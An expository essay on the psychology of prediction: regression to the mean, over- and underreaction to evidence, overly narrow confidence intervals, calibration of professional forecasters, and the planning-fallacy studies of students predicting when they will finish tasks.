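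Kahneman and Tversky described a flight school whose instructors had followed psychologists' advice to praise every manoeuvre that a trainee flew well. After trying this for a while, the instructors said the advice was wrong, because high praise for a difficult manoeuvre usually made the next attempt worse. The next attempt would usually have been worse even without praise, because of regression to the mean. Shouting at a trainee after a terrible attempt will seem to work for the same reason. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that because people tend to praise good performance and punish bad performance, they are likely to conclude that punishment works and reward doesn't.

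None of the graduate students in psychology who were given the instructors' claim suggested regression to the mean, although all of them had presumably studied it. Some thought praise might not work on pilots, or that it made them overconfident.

The same students did little better when the problem was explicitly statistical. They read that a randomly selected person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that a score is the sum of a true score and a random error. They then gave a range for the true score. A score far above the average is more likely to include a lucky error than an unlucky one, so the range should have centred below 140. Of 108 students, 73 centred it on 140, 24 below 140 and 11 above.

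Managers can make the instructors' mistake too. A company that introduces a new estimating procedure after its worst overrun will probably have a smaller overrun next time, even if the procedure is useless. Choosing an estimate because it is low causes a related problem, since the lowest of several bids is probably an underestimate.

### Why the correct rule feels wrong

Representativeness is one explanation for people's wrong predictions. In 1981 Kahneman and Tversky also offered an explanation of why people resist regressive predictions, which are the correct ones. The argument for regressive prediction is that cases that look the same to a forecaster should get the same prediction, and the best single prediction for them is their average outcome. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people find this hard to accept because it conflicts with other beliefs that seem just as reasonable.

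People expect a good prediction rule to make it possible for every prediction to be right. Regressive predictions can't all be right, because they vary less than outcomes do. The officers' predictions could in principle all have been right, even though regressive predictions would have had smaller errors.

People also expect predictions to work the same way in both directions. Suppose the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.5 and are equally spread out. If a father is 10 cm taller than average, the best guess is that his son is 5 cm taller than average. But if all one knows is that a son is 5 cm taller than average, the best guess for his father is 2.5 cm above average, not 10. This asymmetry seems especially odd when both numbers come from the same process, such as two sittings of one test. Predicting the same score again is the only symmetrical rule, and it is hard to see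 how anyone could know that, after a high first score, the second will probably be lower.

Finally, people expect a systematic effect to have a cause. A high first score doesn't cause a lower second one, so people look for something that does, such as complacency after success.

Kahneman and Tversky noted that these beliefs can't be true together. They also cautioned that people don't get every regression problem wrong, and that the rule can seem compelling in some contexts. The humour test may have been one of those contexts.

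### Moderate answers and learning from feedback

In many kinds of task, people avoid the ends of a scale, even when they are only converting numbers from one scale to another, and this makes their answers too moderate. Kahneman and Tversky therefore compared predictions with evaluations instead of with actual outcomes. The habit affects both judgements equally, so it cancels out. Researchers who compare forecasts directly with outcomes could mistake it for an understanding of regression.

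People also learn to moderate their predictions when they see the actual outcomes. Birnbaum (1976), in *Intuitive Numerical Prediction*, trained 53 undergraduates with decks of cards. Each card had a clue on one side and a number to predict on the other, and the numbers averaged 20. One kind of clue had a correlation of .447 with the number and another had .894. In a later test without feedback, 47 of the 53 students relied more on the better clue.

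The students still relied too much on the weaker clue. The best predictions from it ranged from 18 to 22, while Birnbaum's fitted model implies that the students' average predictions ranged from about 17 to 23. With the stronger clue, the best predictions ranged from 16 to 24, and the students' predictions were almost the same.

Ganzach (2009), in *Coherence and correspondence in the psychological analysis of numerical predictions*, disputed Kahneman and Tversky's view that experience does not teach people about regression. In Ganzach's earlier experiments, people made a long series of predictions and learned the outcome each time. Some saw the evidence as bar graphs or percentiles, which clearly show how extreme a value is. Their predictions were at first at least as extreme as the evidence, then became more moderate and approached the correct slope. People who saw the evidence in other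 forms made less extreme predictions from the start. Since Kahneman and Tversky used percentiles in their grade study, some of the extremeness they found may have come from the format.

Matching predictions to the evidence also makes people more consistent, so their predictions, though too extreme, correlate more strongly with the outcomes.

Ganzach and Krantz (1990), in *The psychology of moderate prediction. I. Experience with multiple determination*, found that people who had practised predicting from several pieces of evidence later made considerably more moderate predictions from a single piece.

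### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports both errors in the same people. In the first experiment, with 500 online participants, a computer picked one of two decks with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. Participants saw the suit of one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. If 60% of one deck and 40% of the other are diamonds, a diamond has a 60% chance of having come from the first deck.

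To measure how strong a piece of evidence is, Augenblick and colleagues took the logarithm of the odds it gives. The answers followed this curve closely:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

Converting back to percentages gives the following approximate answers.

| Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

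Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong, with overreaction giving way to underreaction at about 64%. Most earlier experiments of this kind had found underreaction, but those with a single draw had never used evidence weaker than 60%. The overreaction to weak evidence is proportionally large but changes each answer by only about a percentage point. It would matter more to someone who revises a forecast every week in response to minor news.

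Augenblick and colleagues propose that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they settle on a strength closer to what is typical for such evidence. On this account, people regress toward the mean when judging the strength of the evidence rather than when making the forecast. If the explanation is right, people with vaguer ideas of the strength should make larger errors. Errors were larger in earlier rounds, among people whose answers were more erratic, and among those who scored lower on a short reasoning test.

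The pattern also appeared in less artificial settings. Another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as the score changed in an imaginary game. They reacted too much to a basket in the first quarter, when it is weak evidence about the result, and too little in the fourth. Prices in betting and stock-option markets showed a similar pattern. Long before the outcome, the probabilities implied by prices moved more than traders' new information justified, and close to the outcome this excess disappeared or reversed. Traders have money at stake and plenty of practice, but neither seems to eliminate the error completely.

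### Forecasting the next value in a series

Project managers often forecast from the latest figure, such as last month's spending. In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) asked people to forecast random series of numbers. People overreacted to the most recent value, more so when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

Each series followed a simple rule, with an average of zero:

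next value = persistence × latest value + random shock

The best forecast is the latest value when persistence is 1, and always zero when persistence is 0, because the latest value then doesn't help predict later ones. In Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues' 2021 draft of the paper, 207 online participants saw 40 values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds, with a new value appearing each round. Their pay depended on their accuracy. The draft compares the actual persistence with the persistence implied by their forecasts.

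| Actual persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | .45 |
| .2 | .62 |
| .4 | .77 |
| .6 | .85 |
| .8 | .91 |
| 1 | .99 |

When the latest value was worthless for predicting the next one, people still carried 45% of it into their next forecast. Over the 40 rounds, their forecasts got hardly any closer to the best possible forecasts, unlike those in Ganzach's experiments. This may be because Ganzach's participants predicted one quantity from another, while these participants predicted a quantity from its own last value, where repeating the number seems most natural. Statistical knowledge did not help much either. Among 204 engineering and computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who learned the form of the rule that generated the numbers, but not the value of the persistence, overreacted as much as those who did not learn the form.

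Two small changes to the screen did reduce overreaction. One added a red line at zero, and the other required people to click on the value from ten rounds earlier before forecasting. Afrouzi and colleagues think that the latest value comes to mind most easily and distorts people's idea of the long-run average. Both changes resemble the outside view because they direct attention away from the present case and towards the record.

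### Why people react too much in some tasks and too little in others

In most of these experiments, people relied less on weaker evidence, but not by enough. The humour group's slope was about a quarter lower than the rank-converting group's, when it should have been far lower. The weight people gave to the latest value in a series fell from .99 to .45, when it should have fallen to 0. If people adjust too little for the quality of evidence, they will overreact to weak evidence and may underreact to strong evidence. The 1973 studies used weak evidence, such as five adjectives or one lesson, and found predictions that were much too extreme.

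This account is milder than Kahneman and Tversky's, in which people ignore predictability altogether if the evidence resembles the outcome. Most later results favour the milder account, but the concentration test does not, because its unreliability did not affect people's predictions.

How strongly people react to information depends on the type of question as well as the strength of the evidence. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information reacted too little when they inferred the underlying state that had produced it, but too much when they forecast what would come next. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that overreaction is more common in surveys of economic forecasts and underreaction in experiments on inference. *Biases in Belief Updating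 Within and Across Domains* attributes both errors to limited attention, with people starting from what they have learned to expect and adjusting too little for the features of the problem.

Averaging forecasts can hide individual errors. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to news while the average of their forecasts underreacts. This is possible because each forecaster has some information that the others lack, and the average moves only a little when one of them learns something.

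None of these experiments involved a project. If the pattern carries over, estimates should be most excessive at the beginning, when planners have only a sketch and the opening date is years away. Near the end, managers might react too little to clear signs of delay.

Overreaction alone does not explain why projects are late on average, because its errors go in both directions and should roughly cancel out over many projects. Moving estimates towards an average, as researchers have tried with software projects, mainly reduces the scatter of these errors. Overreaction would make most projects late only if planners' first impressions were mostly favourable. Leniency could contribute to favourable impressions, and so could a plan that lists every task but none of the delays.

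## How often the truth falls outside people's confidence intervals

An inaccurate forecast does less harm if it comes with a realistic range. A council that expects a school to take 12 to 30 months to build is more likely to plan for a late opening than one that expects 15 to 17 months. Kahneman and Tversky claimed that people's ranges are too narrow, and psychologists can test this by asking people to give ranges for quantities that can be looked up in an almanac.

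### Counting surprises

A psychologist asks participants about a quantity they don't know exactly, such as the population of a country. Each participant gives a low value that they think the truth has a 1% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Statisticians call these values fractiles, and the range between them is a 98% confidence interval. A true value outside the range is called a surprise.

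One surprise doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated person should have one in every 50 questions. Psychologists therefore ask about many quantities and count the surprises. A low count doesn't require much knowledge, since someone who knows nothing about Burma can avoid a surprise by giving a huge range for its population.

Much of this research goes back to Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard, whose *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* circulated as a draft in 1969 and appeared in a book in 1982. Their participants were students in Harvard Business School courses who already knew the basics of decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. In the first experiment, four subgroups received different instructions for setting the ends of the range. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips report the results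 in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), a review of the early research.

| Instruction for the two ends of the range | Expected surprises | Actual surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of a lower value, 1% of a higher one | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% chance of a lower value, 0.1% of a higher one | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | None | 47% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | No exact figure | 38% |

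The instructions made little difference. Students who thought they were giving the lowest and highest possible values were wrong as often as students who allowed for a 2% chance of error.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same error, reporting that the true value usually falls outside people's 98% ranges between 20% and 50% of the time. The 1977 report's figure of more than 25% came from a later version of their review. They noted that a risk analysis often combines many ranges, and if every range is too narrow, the errors compound instead of cancelling out. They cited a critic of a $3 million study of nuclear reactor safety, which had built up its failure rates from low and high limits at each level.

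### Training

Alpert and Raiffa tried to correct the error. They asked further groups of students to give ranges for ten quantities, explained their results at length, urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", and then asked for ranges for ten new quantities. The share of true values outside the ranges fell from 39% to 23% in the two business school groups, and from 21% to 9% in a group that included students from other departments.

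Kahneman and Tversky cited this study as evidence that urging people to widen their ranges does little. That seems too harsh, since surprises fell by about two-fifths or more, though the trained students still had several times too many. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people who are simply told to do this have no basis for deciding how far to go. An event with a 2% chance feels very unlikely and one with a 30% chance feels fairly likely, so people who accept the correction have to change their whole view of the question.

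Longer training helped, but unevenly. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe 22 students whose rate of surprises (true values outside their intervals) fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions, and two other groups that still had 20% and 24% after five and six sessions. In a later study, *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that what people learned carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of their participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

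People may learn more from feedback that teaches them about the quantity itself. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (2004), people who forecast series of numbers were overconfident at first but improved significantly after feedback, mainly by learning how much random noise the series contained rather than by simply making every range very wide.

### Surprises on unfamiliar questions

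Kahneman and Tversky thought overconfidence increases with ignorance. They asked people for 98% confidence intervals for two air distances that are roughly equal. For London to Tel Aviv, which their respondents knew more about, 15% of the intervals missed the true distance. For New Delhi to Peking, people gave much wider intervals, but 28% still missed. People knew that they knew less about the second route, but didn't widen their intervals enough.

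Two questions are weak evidence. Everyone who answers a question is estimating the same value, so if many people share a mistaken belief about one route, many of their intervals will miss it. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned generally about experiments that ask many people a few questions.

Better evidence comes from a production-scheduling game that Pickhardt and Wallace ran with 32 graduate students, which the review also covers. The students gave ranges for events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The true value fell outside the range 7% of the time for one day ahead, 24% for two and 32% for three. The students saw the results but did not improve over the game's 17 days. Pitz asked people to divide the possible values into three ranges they considered equally likely, so a third of true values should have fallen in the middle range. Only 23% did for the populations of countries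 and 27% for the heights of famous buildings, but 47% did for the ages of famous people. People knew most about the ages, and their middle ranges for these were too wide.

Seeing the record of past values does not necessarily help. Brown gave 31 people 14 quantities to forecast, each with extensive historical data. For the US consumer price index in December 1970, for example, they saw every quarterly value since early 1962. The true values still fell outside their confidence intervals 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest value in the record would have contained the true value. This is one of the clearest cases of people neglecting distributional information, because they had it in front of them and could have used it without any arithmetic.

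### Four proposed causes

The 1977 report lists four causes of narrow ranges. One is that people give too little weight to the quality of their evidence, so they are almost as confident in poor data as in good data. The air-distance estimates fit this explanation, as do the experiments in which people adjusted their predictions too little for weaker evidence.

Another cause is that people trust consistent evidence too much. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict a student's class standing from first-year grades. People made essentially the same prediction from a single B as from an A and a C, but were much more confident in the prediction from the B, even though two grades are more evidence than one. Kahneman and Tversky also suspected that the public would trust a unanimous panel of three experts more than ten experts on a panel of twelve. If each expert judges independently and is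 right 60% of the time, each vote in favour multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Three votes to none therefore multiply the odds by about 3.4, and ten votes to two by about 26.

People also make unstated assumptions. An expert who forecasts a company's revenue usually assumes normal conditions and leaves out war, depression and sabotage, so the resulting range covers only part of the uncertainty. A schedule that assumes no strikes or late deliveries has the same fault. This explanation is plausible, but the report contains no data on how much unstated assumptions narrow people's ranges.

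The fourth proposed cause is anchoring. People usually think of a best guess first, and it pulls both ends of the range towards it. The evidence for this is weak. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration of anchoring, people who started from the number 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people who started from 65 gave 45. Block and Harper (1991) objected that this shows that a number supplied by somebody else can affect an estimate, but not that people anchor on their own best guess when they set a range. In a 1975 study by Selvidge, people who gave the middle values first and the extremes afterwards had 8% surprises, compared with 16% for people who gave the extremes first. If the middle values had acted as an anchor, the first group should have had more surprises.

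### How the question is put

Two questions that are logically the same can produce very different amounts of overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, found that people were much more overconfident when they gave a range for an answer, such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, than when they chose between two possible answers. They also found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they separately gave a low value and a high value, each with 90% confidence, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020). These two requests are equivalent because both leave a 10% chance at each end. Thinking about each end separately probably leads people to consider more of what they know.

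People can be much less overconfident when they judge a range than when they produce one. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, asked 20 students to estimate countries' populations by giving ranges they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain were right. A computer picked the countries at random from 188. Another 20 students saw the same ranges and gave the probability that each was right. Their probabilities were about 10 percentage points too high on average. The reported test statistic implies that the first group's overconfidence was about 16 points greater than theirs. When the second group later produced their own ranges, they were as overconfident as the first.

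Hansson and colleagues explained this without assuming any bias in how people think. On their account, a person estimating Burma's population remembers a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of the continent. Suppose the person remembers three and is certain that Burma's population lies between the smallest and the largest. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or last. A range given with 100% certainty is therefore right only half the time, and simulations by Hansson and colleagues gave the same figure.

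More generally, the range between the smallest and largest of n remembered cases has this chance of containing the next one:

(n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose a builder remembers how long seven similar schools took to build and uses the shortest and longest times as limits. The time for the eighth school has a 75% chance of falling between them. For a 98% chance, the builder would need to remember 99 schools.

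Judging a stated range avoids most of this problem. Someone asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people can work out what share of the countries they remember falls in that range. A share from a small sample is imprecise, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low. The explanation predicted almost no overconfidence among the judges, but they were still about 10 points too confident. Hansson and colleagues suggested this was because both groups tended to remember the same countries.

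Two further experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people evaluated ranges instead of producing them. Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed the explanation further in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues found a similar failure when people estimated the distribution of a whole population. People's answers were about as spread out as the real distribution, with no extra room for their uncertainty about its centre. They were aware of this uncertainty but didn't take enough account of it.

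In a method that Haran developed in a dissertation, people see the full range of possible values split into segments and give each segment a probability. This also reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it. An earlier experiment found a similar improvement, with 5% surprises when people gave probabilities for stated values and 34% when they named the values themselves. Part of the improvement may come from the experimenters' choice of values, which gives people a hint about where the answer might be.

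Some philosophers have questioned whether people understand a request for a 90% range. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay by Mandelkern and a co-author, cites a study in which people gave 90% ranges and then estimated how many were right. The average answer was six out of ten. If people had been 90% confident in their ranges, they would have said nine. Mandelkern and the co-author conclude that the ranges express something closer to 60% confidence. Someone in the discussion below the essay said that most of these studies do not reward people for honest ranges.

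This objection makes the error much smaller. If 90% ranges contain the true value about half the time, as is typical, then people who expected 60% of their ranges to contain it were not far wrong. But a client who receives a "90% range" from a contractor will still rely on it too much, whether the contractor is overconfident or misunderstands percentages.

In a December 2025 post on a statistics blog, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, the psychologist Jonathan Baron thought that no mathematical correction would work consistently because the problem is psychological, but that changing how people think about the question might help a lot. Kahneman and Tversky had favoured calculating ranges from the record of similar cases.

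### Random error and the choice of questions

The truth can also fall outside people's ranges too often when they have no general tendency to be overconfident, because some of their ranges are too narrow and others too wide. Suppose a forecaster's 98% ranges are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If the forecaster's errors follow the normal curve, the narrow ranges will miss the truth about 24% of the time and the wide ones almost never, so about 12% of all the ranges will miss instead of 2%.

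Soll and Klayman found that this kind of variation contributes to overconfidence, but the main cause was that people's ranges were systematically too narrow for what they knew, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Under the same assumptions, a 98% range that is 40% of the correct width will miss about 35% of the time, close to what the early experiments found.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, made a related argument about probabilities. Suppose that people's underlying judgements are perfectly calibrated but the numbers they give vary randomly. Many of their 95% answers will then come from lower underlying judgements, so fewer than 95% of those statements will be true and people will look overconfident. This is regression to the mean. If a researcher instead groups the same answers by how likely the events really were,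 people look underconfident.

Other critics blamed the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions with unexpected answers, and people who reason sensibly will get too many of these wrong. Harvey (1997) reviewed both objections and concluded that some overconfidence remained after researchers corrected for the choice of questions. Harvey also thought that critics who argued from random error used "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain.

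These objections are strongest for two-choice quizzes, where overconfidence is fairly small, and don't account for the narrow ranges people produce themselves. Hansson and colleagues picked their countries at random, so unusual questions can't be the reason their students were overconfident. Soll and Klayman measured the effect of random variation and found that most of the error remained. Question format is a stronger challenge, since the error nearly disappears when people judge a stated range instead of producing one. But project planners usually have to produce a range, which is the format in which people do worst.

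### Narrow ranges and a high opinion of oneself

"Overconfidence" has several meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself compared with other people, and being too sure of one's beliefs, which they call overprecision. A student who thinks they got five quiz answers right when they got three has overestimated their performance. A student who is sure of being top of the class but is in the middle has overrated themselves compared with their classmates. People who give ranges that are too narrow show overprecision.

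The first two errors depend on difficulty in opposite ways. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Overprecision is more persistent. Moore and Healy found that how researchers ask the question affects the size of the error but does not reverse it, although earlier research has a few exceptions, such as Pitz's results for the ages of famous people.

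Two-choice questions do not separate overprecision, which is being too certain of a fact, from overestimating one's own performance. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone is making both errors, because they are also overestimating their chance of being right. Questions that ask for a numerical range can separate the two. A planner can be modest about their own ability and still give a range that is too narrow, or give a wide range around a wildly optimistic date. Overprecision helps explain why safety margins run out, but like overreaction, it does not explain why projects are late much more often than early.

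### Weather forecasters and other professionals

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for ranges that should have missed the next day's high temperature 25% of the time. The ranges missed it 27% of the time in 132 forecasts and 21% of the time in 432.

This evidence is narrow, because only five forecasters set their own ranges in this way, and none gave the extreme 1% values at which students did so badly. Staël von Holstein found much worse results in a study of 28 participants who forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and rainfall over the next five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that 30% of the outcomes were surprises, compared with an expected 2%. Good calibration may therefore depend on making one familiar forecast every day rather than on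 being a weather forecaster.

Even daily feedback does not always correct ranges that are too narrow. For more than a year, an expert predicted attendance at 175 film showings in two local cinemas and learned the result each time. About 5% of the results were beyond the values the expert called astonishingly high or low, which is quite good, but only 37% fell within the ranges that should have contained half of them. Any improvement came in the first few days.

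Expertise without regular feedback seems to help even less. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked students at the University of California, San Diego, and information technology professionals about both the university and the technology industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower.

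In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) analysed more than 13,300 stock market forecasts by company finance chiefs, collected over ten years of surveys. Every quarter, the executives gave an 80% confidence interval for the market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the interval only 36% of the time. Executives lowered the bottom of their intervals when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, and their calibration was worst at those times.

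The large number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Ten years of quarterly surveys cover only about 40 market outcomes, and those overlap, so a few extreme years could account for many of the misses. However, executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' prospects, which are much closer to project planning. CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated*, a column on the study, describes the company ranges as unrealistically narrow too. A later working paper by Graham, Harvey, Payne and colleagues followed executives who took part repeatedly. After the market fell outside their ranges, they gave wider ones, but still not wide enough.

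Professional economic forecasters do little better over long periods. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for probabilities as well as best guesses. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) examined 16,559 of its forecasts. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. The forecasters were experienced and regularly learned how their forecasts had turned out.

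New York Fed researchers got a more favourable result for short-term forecasts. They reported on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that the uncertainty forecasters stated in the same survey matched the size of their later errors for forecasts of up to a year, but not for longer ones. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) attributes the mismatch to forecasters underestimating how much conditions can change over a long period. The result may differ from Campbell and Moore's because of the measure used. A forecaster can have a realistic idea of the typical error and still put too much probability on one outcome.

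Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, used the same survey to look for the source of the error. They split each forecast revision into a part that followed from public information and a part that did not, and concluded that forecasters trust their private information too much. This resembles the neglect of distributional information, because forecasters give too much weight to what they alone know compared with what everyone can look up.

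Professionals and amateurs can be well calibrated under the right conditions. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) studied a three-year tournament in which thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. The forecasters were only slightly overconfident, and training reduced their overconfidence further. They repeatedly gave probabilities for clearly defined events and learned the outcomes.

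## Studies of people predicting when they will finish their own tasks

Overreaction and narrow ranges cannot explain why finishing late is so much more common than finishing early, so psychologists have also looked for a one-sided error. They ask people when they will finish something and then check when they did. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) is the best-known work of this kind. Buehler, Griffin and Ross had found little research on the subject, so they ran five studies with psychology students.

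Students seem to know that they often finish late. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, they reported finishing about two-thirds of their earlier projects later than expected.

### Theses and everyday tasks

In the first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 students who were completing an honours thesis, a long research project in the final year of a degree. The students predicted when they would submit it, and when they would submit it if everything went as well, or as poorly, as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

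| Prediction | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. This leaves out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average was higher. Fewer than half finished by their worst-case dates, though almost all should have if those dates had been true worst cases.

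The correlation between predicted and actual times was .77, so students who expected to take longer usually did. Many students finished within 5 or 10 days of their best estimate, some were extremely late, and almost nobody was very early. The worst-case dates were less optimistic on average, but they missed the actual dates by about as much (23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates).

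A thesis is an unusual task, and this one had no external deadline. In the second study, 104 students each described a school task and another task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. On average, they expected to finish the school task in 5.8 days but took 10.7, and expected to finish the other task in 5.0 days but took 9.2. They were 74% confident of finishing the school task by the predicted time, but only 37% did.

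The design probably exaggerates the delays. The students chose tasks they intended to finish within a week, so their predictions couldn't be much longer than that, but the tasks could take any amount of time. This doesn't explain their overconfidence, since they could have said they were only 40% sure.

Sixty-two of the students had a deadline for the school task, on average 12.9 days away. They expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, and about four-fifths met the deadline. Finishing times correlated .82 with the deadlines and predictions only .23, so the students were working to the deadline even though they expected to finish long before it.

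### What people think about while predicting

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. Only 44% finished by the predicted time, although they were 84% confident on average that they would. The delays were smaller than in the earlier studies. Students who had finished by the time the researchers called took 7.1 days instead of the 6.0 they had expected.

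Two research assistants sorted the thoughts into categories. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about plans for the project, such as which day to start, and 3% were about problems that might come up. Another 6% were about past successes and 1% about past problems.

The students were clearly taking the inside view, but the study doesn't show that this caused their errors. Those who finished on time were not significantly more likely to mention the past than those who didn't. People may also leave out thoughts that influence them. For example, the students seldom mentioned their deadlines, though their predictions followed the deadlines closely, with a correlation of .87.

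The students then explained one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. Independent raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to the project than their reasons for the friend's. This could be because people excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others, but the students chose which occasions to describe and may have picked unusual ones.

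### Linking the past to the present

In the fourth study, 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Half had one week to finish it and half had two, and the computer recorded when they finished. Before predicting, one group described how far ahead of the deadline they had usually finished similar assignments. A second group did the same, worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on their past experience, of how that could happen. A control group made predictions without these exercises.

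| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did not by itself make predictions more realistic. The students said they usually finished about a day before the deadline and read an instruction to keep this in mind, but they still made almost the same predictions as the control group. This result fits Bar-Hillel's explanation of base-rate neglect, because the students knew their record but didn't treat it as relevant to the new task.

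Linking the past to the tutorial removed the optimism on average, but it didn't make the predictions more accurate, as they were now too late about as often as too early. The students also weren't simply applying their own records, since their usual finishing times didn't correlate significantly with their predictions in any group.

If participants had based their predictions on their records, they would have been too pessimistic. On average, they finished the tutorial nearly four days before the deadline, not the one day their records implied. Either they remembered their past assignments badly or those assignments were the wrong reference class for a one-hour tutorial. Buehler and colleagues also acknowledged that writing a less optimistic story might have changed the predictions even if the story had not referred to the past.

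### Predicting for someone else

In the fifth study, another 123 students predicted when members of the control group would finish the tutorial. Each observer saw one person's deadline and prediction, along with the thoughts the person had written down while predicting, the person's record with similar assignments, or both.

The observers predicted 8.5 days on average. The people doing the tutorial had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers erred by slightly more, in the opposite direction. The observers considered the past far more, with 48% mentioning it, compared with 2% of the people predicting for themselves. However, observers who had not seen the person's record still predicted 8.0 days, compared with 8.8 for those who had seen only the record, so most of their caution must have come from something else. Buehler and colleagues suggested that observers were judging whether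 someone else's prediction was believable, which led them to consider what could go wrong.

Observers can also be misled by irrelevant information. In an experiment in *More time, more work* (Goswami and Urminsky, 2020), 116 people solved the same online jigsaw puzzle with a limit of 5 minutes, 15 minutes or no limit. Other people, who were offered a bonus for accuracy, then estimated how long the average solver had taken. With the 5-minute limit, solvers took 2.2 minutes and observers estimated 3.5. With the 15-minute limit, solvers took 2.8 minutes and observers estimated 6.9.

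Goswami and Urminsky think people associate long time limits with big jobs. Limits still affected people's estimates when they knew that the limit was arbitrary and that the worker hadn't heard about it, and limits also affected the estimates of experienced managers. A second opinion from a manager may therefore reduce a planner's optimism but add a different error.

### The scenario account

Buehler and colleagues concluded that people predict when they will finish a task by imagining a story that leads from the plan to the finished task. Since the story is about the future, they have little reason to think about the past. Even if they do, they may not find a past task that seems similar enough. And when they remember being late, they often blame something exceptional. An academic who never finishes the work she takes home for the weekend might blame a visit from her in-laws, and expect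 to finish everything on a weekend when her in-laws aren't coming.

This account explains how people can know that they are usually late and still make optimistic predictions. It also complements Kahneman and Tversky's argument that some delay is likely even when each possible delay is unlikely. The academic may be right that the in-laws won't come next weekend, but something else will probably come up.

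The evidence that people explain away their late finishes is mixed. In the fourth study, students who finished late considered the reasons more temporary and more specific to the assignment than students who finished on time did. But Buehler and colleagues pointed out that the students may have been right, because people with stable lives may finish on time for stable reasons, while people with less predictable lives may be late because of one-off events.

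### Finishing late and working longer

The time a person spends working on a task differs from the time it takes them to finish it. The tutorial took about an hour of work, but the control group expected to finish it in 5.5 days and took 6.8. They could have estimated the working time correctly but misjudged what else they would be doing that week.

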